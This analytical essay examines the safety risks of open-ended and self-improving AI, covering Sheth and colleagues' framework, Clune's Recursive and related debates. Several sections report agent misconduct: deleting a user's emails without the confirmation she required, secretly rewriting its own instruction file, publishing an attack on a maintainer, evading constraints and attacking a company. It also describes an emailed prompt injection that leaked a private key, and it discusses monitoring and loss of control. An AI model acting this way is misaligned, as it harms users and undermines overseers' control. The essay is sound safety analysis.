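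### A safety certificate that expires

Sheth and colleagues borrow the definition on which a system is open-ended if its products stay novel and learnable to an observer, and they add a measure of harm. Let h(A) be the harm that a future product A would do, and M the observer's knowledge after seeing the first t products. Then:

estimated risk of A at time t = expected value of h(A), given M

A product counts as acceptably safe if this estimate is at most some threshold ε. Certification fails if one product meets the threshold but a later one exceeds it.

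Suppose a system designs industrial solvents, and reviewers accept up to one expected injury a year. The tenth solvent resembles familiar ones, so they estimate 0.2 injuries and approve it. The two-hundredth relies on chemistry nobody has used before, and they estimate 5. The reviewers could learn very little about the risk of the two-hundredth solvent from approving the tenth.

Regulators don't treat approval of one chemical, such as a solvent, as approval of the next. It is much easier to make that mistake with a new version of the same agent, because people tend to assume they are still using the agent they tested.

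In the solvent example, the reviewers can foresee the danger. The formula uses the observer's knowledge at time t to judge both products, so it describes a risk that somebody has already noticed. It leaves out a worse case, in which the reviewers also estimate 0.2 for the two-hundredth solvent because they have never encountered the way it causes injuries.

### The seven risks

Unpredictability is first on Sheth and colleagues' list, and it follows fairly directly from the novelty half of the definition. Someone watching a system that makes scientific discoveries therefore can't tell early on which discoveries, if any, would help people build biological weapons.

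An open-ended system may have no goal that its designers specified, so its values depend on how the whole process works and can also change as it runs. Tests of its values then become outdated, as tests of its products do.

Poor traceability makes all this harder to investigate. Researchers often find out why a system did something by changing one thing and comparing the results. In a long open-ended run, a small early change can affect everything that follows, so the comparison may reveal little about the cause. This concern seems right for a search that keeps no records, but the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of ancestors, which makes its agents easier to trace than most of what a language model learned in pretraining.

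Designers of open-ended systems also give up some control in exchange for creativity, and guidance that works early on may stop working. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the tradeoff between control and creativity by imagining two societies that both want a particular technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and what they may share. The free society would probably discover more, possibly including better weapons, and it is unclear how to get most of the benefit with little of the risk.

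Sheth and colleagues also warn about wasted resources. FunSearch, which uses a language model to search for programs, took about a million iterations to find a useful new rule for packing items into bins. Using that much computation is hardly a safety problem. The social risks Sheth and colleagues describe are more serious. Discoveries could arrive faster than institutions can respond, people's values could shift to fit what the machines produce, and nobody may be clearly responsible for any harm.

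Finally, they claim that nobody can maximise safety, speed and novelty together, and that improving any two makes the third worse. This is plausible for a system that already makes the best use of its resources, but a better safety test could make one that doesn't safer with little loss of speed or novelty.

### Surprising products and surprising harm

Novelty concerns the observer's error in predicting A, while risk depends on h(A), which can be easy to predict even when A isn't. For example, an observer playing a strong chess program might give the move it plays next only a one-in-five chance and still be 99% sure that it will beat them. The running total of coin flips from the previous section is harmless, even though it meets the whole definition of open-endedness.

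So the argument also needs the premise that some of the products the system can reach would do serious harm, and that people can't identify or block these in time. Sheth and colleagues come close to conceding this for values. They write that the failure of certification is "not derivable from novelty and learnability alone" and also requires a notion of alignment with human values.

The premise is false for some open-ended systems and plausible for others. We can predict how a chess game will end because we know the program's objective, and we know the program can't hurt anyone because it can only move pieces. POET's obstacle courses, however strange they become, are harmless because the system is similarly limited in what it can do. With an open-ended agent that has internet access and no fixed goal, we can't rely on a known objective or on limited actions. In that case the chess example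 supports Sheth and colleagues, who stress that open-ended systems lack a stable objective from which to predict anything.

Knowing a system's goal isn't enough for safety. A weaker chess player can predict that the stronger one will win, but will still lose. Even if open-ended searches have the higher-level regularities that Ecoffet and colleagues hope for, these will help with safety only if we can learn something about harm from them.

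This suggests putting more effort into limiting what a system's products can affect, because such limits can work even if nobody can predict the products. Sheth and colleagues recommend isolated environments and limits on real-world actions, but as one item in a long list. I expect most of the early safety benefit to come from these measures.

### Are the examples open-ended?

Sheth and colleagues accept that fully open-ended systems are not yet widely deployed, but cite cases from 2026 that they regard as precursors. Most involve OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model operate a person's computer, email and messaging apps.

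Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, told an OpenClaw agent to ask before acting on her inbox, but it began deleting her emails anyway. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the set-up had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but the agent lost the instruction when working on the real one. Yue said this happened during context compaction, when the program shortens the earlier part of a long session to make room (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1542*). The agent wasn't inventing anything or changing its goals, so this was a memory failure in an ordinary long-running agent. It still shows that passing a test in one setting doesn't establish that an agent is safe in another.

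Another case is closer to open-endedness. OpenClaw agents keep their instructions in plain text files, including one called SOUL.md that describes their personality. An agent can edit these files itself, according to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*. Sheth and colleagues cite a report of an agent that scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to its own SOUL.md. People noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later.

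A similar case is better documented. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the plotting library matplotlib, rejected code from an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun, and the agent published a 1,100-word attack on him. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction (AI Incident Database, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, 2026). The agent's SOUL.md file contained the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". Its anonymous operator didn't know when either line had appeared, and either the agent or the operator may have written them. This is a failure of traceability, but a dated history of changes to that one text file would have settled the question.

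The evidence about drift in large groups comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the posts of 9,214 agents with the personas they had declared. After their most upvoted post, 71% of the agents wrote posts less like their persona, and average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. But similarity also declined with time, so the upvotes may not have caused the drop. Formulaic posts for trading a token made up 57% of the dataset, and an agent that started writing them would also seem to drift from its persona.

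Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same platform. They found that agents largely ignored feedback and showed "profound inertia rather than adaptation". The vocabulary kept changing while the average content stayed almost the same, which seems more like random noise than an open-ended system. Neither study measured whether the agents became less safe.

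Sheth and colleagues' last example is a security audit that they say found 512 vulnerabilities in ClawHub, a public collection of add-on skills for OpenClaw. Kaspersky's *Don’t get pinched*, the source they cite, attributes these vulnerabilities to OpenClaw itself. It also reports that people published more than 230 malicious skills in under a week. This is good evidence that a popular product can grow faster than its security, but people wrote the malicious skills, and an unmoderated app store would have the same problem.

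### How different are ordinary models?

Sheth and colleagues contrast open-ended systems with AI that has a fixed objective, a bounded task and little need for testing after training. This description of other AI fits an image classifier much better than the leading models of 2026, because companies keep releasing new versions of those models, train them partly on automatically generated tasks, and give them memory and tools.

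Ordinary models also surprise their makers. The AI Agent Store's *Ethics & Safety Weekly AI News* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered a new kind of misbehaviour, "calculator hacking", while testing a model before release. Ordinary models can also be hard to trace. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Some of their failures have nothing to do with novelty. Kaspersky describes a demonstration in which someone emailed hidden instructions to an OpenClaw user, and the agent handed over a private key when asked to check the mail.

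Open-ended systems still differ from ordinary models in two ways. A released model's weights stay fixed until its developer changes them, but an open-ended system may have changed before test results arrive. A search that rewards novelty also favours behaviour unlike anything people have tested, which ordinary training produces mostly by accident.

These are good reasons for dedicated research, but they look like differences of degree, and Sheth and colleagues themselves place systems on a continuum. It may be more useful to classify systems by how much they can change between safety checks. That would group the Darwin Gödel Machine with an agent that edits its own SOUL.md, whether or not either is formally open-ended, and would exclude a fixed model that writes hundreds of new proofs.

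### Replies to three objections

Sheth and colleagues answer three opposing views. One is that groups of agents may learn to regulate themselves. Their reply, described in the section on cooperation, is that coordination is poor evidence of safety.

Another is that open-ended methods make AI safer, for example by inventing varied attacks that expose a model's weaknesses. They call this an important point in favour of such methods, but say the same mechanisms can produce failures that are harder to predict. Both claims can be true. Using open-ended search to write attacks inside a laboratory is fairly safe, because people expect the attacks to be harmful and can contain them.

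The third objection is that safety measures for open-ended systems will either fail or destroy the creativity that makes the systems valuable. Sheth and colleagues reply that they don't want to constrain development broadly, and that studying the risks early could prevent harsher regulation later. This answers the worry about creativity but not the worry that the measures will fail. Not wanting to constrain development broadly also fits awkwardly with their statement elsewhere that the risks must be addressed "before further development".

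### What evidence supports the proposals?

They propose oversight that adapts as the system changes. Monitors that need little compute would screen everything and pass suspicious cases to more capable reviewers, and some overseers might be open-ended too. The closest evidence is the experiment in which updated tests led searches to drop programs that had become unsafe. That supports updating the tests, but it doesn't show that an overseer can keep up with a system that is inventing new behaviour. The reviewers would never see harmful products that the monitors missed. An open-ended overseer would also need safety checks, and those checks would become outdated as the overseer changed.

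A second proposal is to limit how much each product may differ from the last, or how far the search may move from behaviour known to be safe. Small steps should make a system easier to follow, but their risks can compound. If each change raises the risk by at most 5%, a hundred changes can multiply it by about 131, turning a risk of 1 in 10,000 into roughly 1 in 76. Limiting the total distance from a fixed starting point would prevent this, but would also stop the search from going far. The size of a change is also a poor guide to its danger. Renaming every variable in a program changes a lot of text and does no harm, while the small edit that made an agent store an old permission was unsafe.

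They also suggest rules that the system must never break. Yue's inbox shows why an agent's memory is a bad place to keep such a rule. A program outside the agent that refused to delete anything without confirmation would have worked even after the agent forgot the rule.

They say alignment training should continue as the system evolves and respond to changes in human feedback. This could conflict with their warning that a system's products may reshape people's values. A method that tracks what people currently approve of would adapt to the changed values, and the change would register as success.

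Continuous evaluation has the best evidence behind it, although the evidence comes from ordinary models. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation takes the openings of real conversations, with identifying details removed, and has a new model continue them to estimate how often it will misbehave after release. AI Agent Store reports that a check on about 1.3 million conversations found a median error of a factor of about 1.5. If the true rate were 6 in 100,000, about half the estimates would fall between 4 and 9 in 100,000. The method estimates this rate without predicting what the model will say in any particular conversation, much as we can predict that a chess program will win without knowing which moves it will make.

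Safety evidence from past conversations applies only if future conversations resemble them, and an open-ended system would tend to move away from its past behavior. *Agents of Chaos* notes that there is little evidence about how agents fail when they run continuously and can modify themselves. Sheth and colleagues want benchmarks that change along with the system, but a falling failure rate could then mean either that the system had become safer or that the test had become easier, so evaluators would need to keep some of the questions fixed.

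Researchers could use the same approach to measure how quickly a safety certificate expires. They could take records from one generation of a self-rewriting agent, forecast the failure rates of later generations, and see how fast the forecast error grows. If forecasts were still within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rates after fifty generations, occasional checks might be enough. If they became useless after three, developers would have to test almost every change before running it.

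## Why do people who see the risk still build such systems?

Clune expected readers to ask why he was promoting research that he thought was more dangerous than the alternative. In the 2019 paper, he answers that technology does more good than harm, that society is better off knowing about this path, and that somebody will probably take it anyway if it is the fastest. He writes that the decision to make the idea public was not easy, and he had discussed it at length with people who disagreed.

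### The case for publishing

The argument from technology's record seems weak, and Clune says that this technology "could prove an exception to the rule". We can learn little from ordinary inventions about one that might end civilisation. The record also has a selection effect. Only people whose civilisation has survived can look back on it, so it would look good even if some past risks had been large.

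The argument that society should know is better. Nobody can prepare for a danger they haven't heard of, and the basic idea was already public, since Stanley and colleagues had presented open-endedness as a possible path to AI two years earlier. But this argument only justifies describing the path, and Clune also encourages researchers to pursue it, which wasn't necessary to explain the danger. He argues that even a 1–5% chance of reaching general AI first would justify a matching share of research investment, provided the benefits outweigh the risks. He also tells researchers that the field is uncrowded, so rivals are less likely to publish the same ideas first.

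When several people could each release an idea, the most optimistic of them effectively decides for everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. If ten researchers each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging an idea safe to publish, the chance that at least one would publish it would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Clune sensibly consulted others first, but he went ahead despite the objections.

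Clune compares the risk to a 1% chance that an asteroid will destroy civilisation within ten or a hundred years, which we would be foolish not to discuss. The comparison is a good reason to discuss AI-GAs, but developing them might bring dangerous AI closer, whereas tracking an asteroid doesn't bring it closer. It therefore supports building AI-GAs only if the technology is coming whatever the researchers who develop them do.

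### Would someone build it anyway?

In 2019 Clune wrote that he struggled to think of powerful technologies that humanity had not invented soon after it became able to, but he made his conclusion conditional ("if it is inevitable"). In his later essay he drops the condition. He now believes humanity will inevitably make self-improving AI, so he thinks the best thing he can do is help make it safe.

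The historical evidence is hard to assess, because we rarely hear about technologies that nobody built. Human cloning is a possible counterexample to Clune's generalisation. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys about two decades later, yet nobody has credibly reported cloning a person. But a company or country would gain little advantage from cloning a person and could gain an enormous one from self-improving AI, so the generalisation may still hold for AI.

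Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that joining in makes the world safer. Let p be the chance that someone else would build the system if a careful team stayed out. If the team's joining means that the system certainly gets built, then joining lowers the risk only when:

risk if the careful team builds it < p × risk if others build it

Suppose the careful team's system would carry a 15% risk of catastrophe and the others' system 20% (both numbers are invented). Building it then lowers the risk only if p, the probability that the others would build one anyway, is above 75%. If p is 50%, staying out leaves a risk of 10%, which is lower than the careful team's 15%. The smaller the team's safety advantage, the closer p has to be to 100%. If the others would have taken five years longer, the team's work leaves five fewer years for safety research, even if p is 100%.

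Accepting the inevitability argument can also make the system more likely to be built, because the probability that someone else will build it depends on the decisions of people who are making the same estimate. Several companies could each build the system because they expect the others to, even if every one of them would prefer that they all stop.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company focuses on recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build better AI, which then helps build its own successor) because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He stresses that he is not claiming that greatly accelerating such research is the right collective choice, especially in the short term. He calls it "where the current path leads" and says everyone needs to make a conscious choice about how to proceed.

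Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, points out that companies can steer AI progress and have so far largely steered it towards self-improvement. Pachocki himself gives the example of OpenAI, which thinks it could make its models better at mathematics research with more focus, but gives this less priority because automating AI research and alignment work seems more urgent.

So the argument looks much stronger for a single researcher than for the whole field, because one person who leaves probably changes p very little. The leaders of the largest companies can change it a lot by agreeing to slow down or supporting rules that bind everyone.

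Clune's other main reason in the essay is that the benefits outweigh the risks. He thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases, create abundance and relieve pressure on the natural world. This reason is in some tension with his claim that somebody will build self-improving AI anyway. If that is true, the cures will come without him, and his work can only affect how soon they come and how safely. Getting them sooner probably also means facing the risks sooner.

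He also argues that open-ended methods can make AI safer, and cites Rainbow Teaming, an automated search for varied attacks on a model. This is a good reason to work on open-ended search but a weaker reason to build self-improving AI, since researchers can use such a search to test other people's models.

### From a proposal to a company

Clune kept warning about AI in the years between the paper and the company. He advised officials in the United States, Canada and Europe, and in 2024 he co-authored *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a *Science* article with Yoshua Bengio as lead author. Clune describes it as a call for humanity to prioritise AI safety.

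Recursive Superintelligence, now usually called Recursive, came out of secrecy on 13 May 2026. According to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026), it had fewer than 30 employees and no product, and investors valued it at $4.65 billion. Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce, leads it. His seven co-founders include Clune and Tim Rocktäschel, a co-author of the paper by Hughes and colleagues arguing that superintelligence must be open-ended. In July, Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026) announced a deal to supply Recursive with computing power.

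The company's plan is recognisably Clune's. On its home page, Recursive cites evolution and human culture as open-ended processes and repeats his argument that AI-driven methods keep replacing hand-designed ones. It concludes that the fastest path to superintelligence is AI that improves itself through open-ended search. The company plans to start with AI research, then move to other sciences. In an interview, *AI that improves itself indefinitely*, Socher said that the whole process of thinking up, carrying out and checking research ideas would be automatic, eventually even in the physical sciences. In a talk that summer, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, Socher (2026) called the goal a "Eureka machine" that would make nearly all of humanity's future inventions.

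The home page's two sentences on safety promise to prioritise it throughout and to maximise benefits while reducing risks. Clune's essay adds that the company will scale up its safety work "as needed" as the technology becomes more powerful. Neither text names a capability at which the company would pause, or an outside body that would check its work. Scaling up "as needed" also depends on people noticing the need in time, and Clune warned in 2019 that they might not.

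The first results came out in June, in Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026). The system proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment, checks the result and uses what it learned to choose the next experiment. It set records on three benchmarks:

| Task | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|
| Train the best small language model in five minutes on one graphics processor (error, lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
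| Train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| Speed up 235 small programs for graphics processors (1 is the estimated optimum) | 0.699 | 0.754 |

The first two are improvements of about 3%, and the third closes 18% of the remaining gap. The previous records were hard to beat. On the first task, the system competed with dozens of people and hundreds of their AI agents, and it beat them even when it started from a much weaker design. Recursive notes that the system may not have rediscovered the public tricks independently, because they may already have been in the training data of the models inside it. Before comparing results, the team removed minor reward hacks from the earlier record and averaged its rescored result over ten random seeds.

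In the same interview, Socher said that asking AI to make "some other thing better" is just improvement, not recursive self-improvement. By that standard, these results are not recursive self-improvement, because the system was improving small models and chip code. The tasks also have quick, clear scores, which most research lacks. The AI company Prime Intellect ran 153 automated attempts at a version of the second task, and writes in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* that it has no strong conviction that methods found this way would carry over to real model training.

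The Japanese company Sakana AI, which helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, set up a laboratory for recursive self-improvement in 2026. It wants self-improvement that needs few attempts and modest computing power, so that countries without huge data centres can build advanced AI. Its earlier system ShinkaEvolve solved optimisation problems with only 150 samples. The Decoder's *Sakana AI bets AI that improves itself* points out that nobody has yet shown such methods can make up for the advantage of large data centres.

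Sakana is more specific than Recursive about what can go wrong. It says it has seen searches that drifted from familiar territory, changes that systems made to themselves that passed benchmarks but failed in use, and agents that got around their constraints. It calls these the central engineering problem. It has also promised to publish negative results and build verifiable safety mechanisms into its loops, according to heise's *AIs that program themselves*.

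If Sakana succeeds, though, many more groups could run self-improving AI. That would spread the benefits, but it would also raise p and make any agreement to slow down much harder to enforce.

### Will the loop close?

The idea of a runaway loop is old. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Whether this happens depends on how much each round of improvement contributes to the next. Suppose the first round makes an AI 10% better at research, and each later round adds g times as much as the one before. If g is below 1, the total gain can never exceed:

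10% / (1 − g)

If g is 0.5, the AI never gets more than 20% better, but if g is 1.1, it is over 570% better after twenty rounds and its improvement is still accelerating. A few early successes are consistent with either value of g.

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (January 2026) gives sceptics some direct evidence. It describes a system that carried out a language model's research ideas and used the results as a reward for training the model. Training improved the average idea but not the best ones, on which discovery mainly depends. The model had settled on a few ideas that were easy to implement. Open-ended search is designed to prevent this loss of variety, so the result is more of a problem for simple reward-driven loops than for Clune's approach. The model was also fairly small, with about 30 billion parameters.

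In Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says that earlier attempts to have AI improve AI brought minor gains and no big creative leaps. He adds that, for years, people have used one generation of models to write code for the next. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (2026), invertedpassion sees a similar use of AI as evidence that a crude form of recursive self-improvement is already happening, because AI agents now help companies build the environments for training new models faster.

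Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, questions METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. Besides redacting key evidence, Anthropic had commissioned the report and was about to sell shares. These are good reasons to be careful with the exact figure. But other evidence points the same way. OpenAI reported in September that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. (This measures effort, and a day of an agent's effort may be worth much less than a day of a person's.)

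Sceptics therefore seem to have a stronger case for doubting that AI can run the whole loop alone than for doubting that it is speeding up research. Even a partial loop could be dangerous, since people might have only a nominal role while AI made most of the important choices.

### Improving together

Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, accept much of the ambition but want to keep people involved. They propose training AI specifically to do research with people, from choosing the problem to analysing the errors, and building benchmarks to measure how well it collaborates. They expect this to be faster than autonomous self-improvement because people and AI are currently good at different things. They also expect it to be safer because people can redirect the work at every step.

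Their position paper has no experiments. *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) provides some support. It describes a method that trains agents on tasks where a simulated user gives feedback and changes the requirements along the way. The agents did significantly better than baselines on programming tasks, so developers can train agents to collaborate. But this doesn't show that people working with such agents would build better AI faster than agents working alone.

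The claim that co-improvement is faster would also hold only for a time. Weston and Foerster expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas, and at some point a human partner will slow it down. After that, companies would keep co-improvement only if they valued safety enough or the law required it. Weston and Foerster also expect the process to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself, so their proposal leads to the same kind of system, though it might give people more influence over it and more time to understand it.

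### Stopping or slowing down

Others want companies to stop. In November 2026 a group that included Steven Pinker and several Nobel laureates signed a statement against Anthropic's pursuit of self-improving AI. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, calls on Anthropic to stop immediately and to push for binding laws that would make its competitors do the same. The demand for laws answers the inevitability argument, because an effective law would lower p for everyone. Aguirre also claims that most experts expect people to lose control of AI that improves itself autonomously. He cites no survey, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in September that such AI must be pursued "very carefully, if at all".

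Pachocki's strongest reason for continuing to train smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other dangerous AI. But he thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Kahn reports that OpenAI had already paused some training after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face. So companies can hold back even while they compete, though one company's short pause is far from an industry-wide agreement. OpenAI has admitted that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full, aligned self-improvement.

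### How much risk is acceptable?

Several of these disagreements are about facts. Better measurements could show whether each round of self-improvement makes the next one easier, and experiments could show whether people speed up AI research or hold it back. Whether companies and countries would keep to an agreement is also a factual question, although the answer depends partly on their choices.

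But people can agree on the facts and still disagree about what to do. Evan Hubinger, whose analysis of mesa-optimizers appeared earlier, is now Anthropic's head of alignment. The Future of Life Institute quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Someone who shares that estimate could conclude that nobody should build such systems, or that careful people should be the ones to build them.

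Clune's appeal to people dying of leukaemia and Alzheimer's disease is a serious argument, because delay would also do harm. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. Even if superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, a year's delay would save as many lives as it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by 0.75 percentage points. That leaves the factual question of whether a year of safety research would lower the risk that much, and the moral questions of whether to add up lives in this way and how much to count the future generations that extinction would prevent. Counting those generations would favour delay much more strongly.

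Even if the benefits are likely to outweigh the risks, as Clune believes, he and his co-founders may not be entitled to make that choice for others. A patient can accept a dangerous treatment for themselves, but a company that builds self-improving AI takes the risk for everyone, including people who would refuse it. Pachocki and Aguirre disagree about how fast to go, but both want binding rules that would take part of the decision away from the companies.
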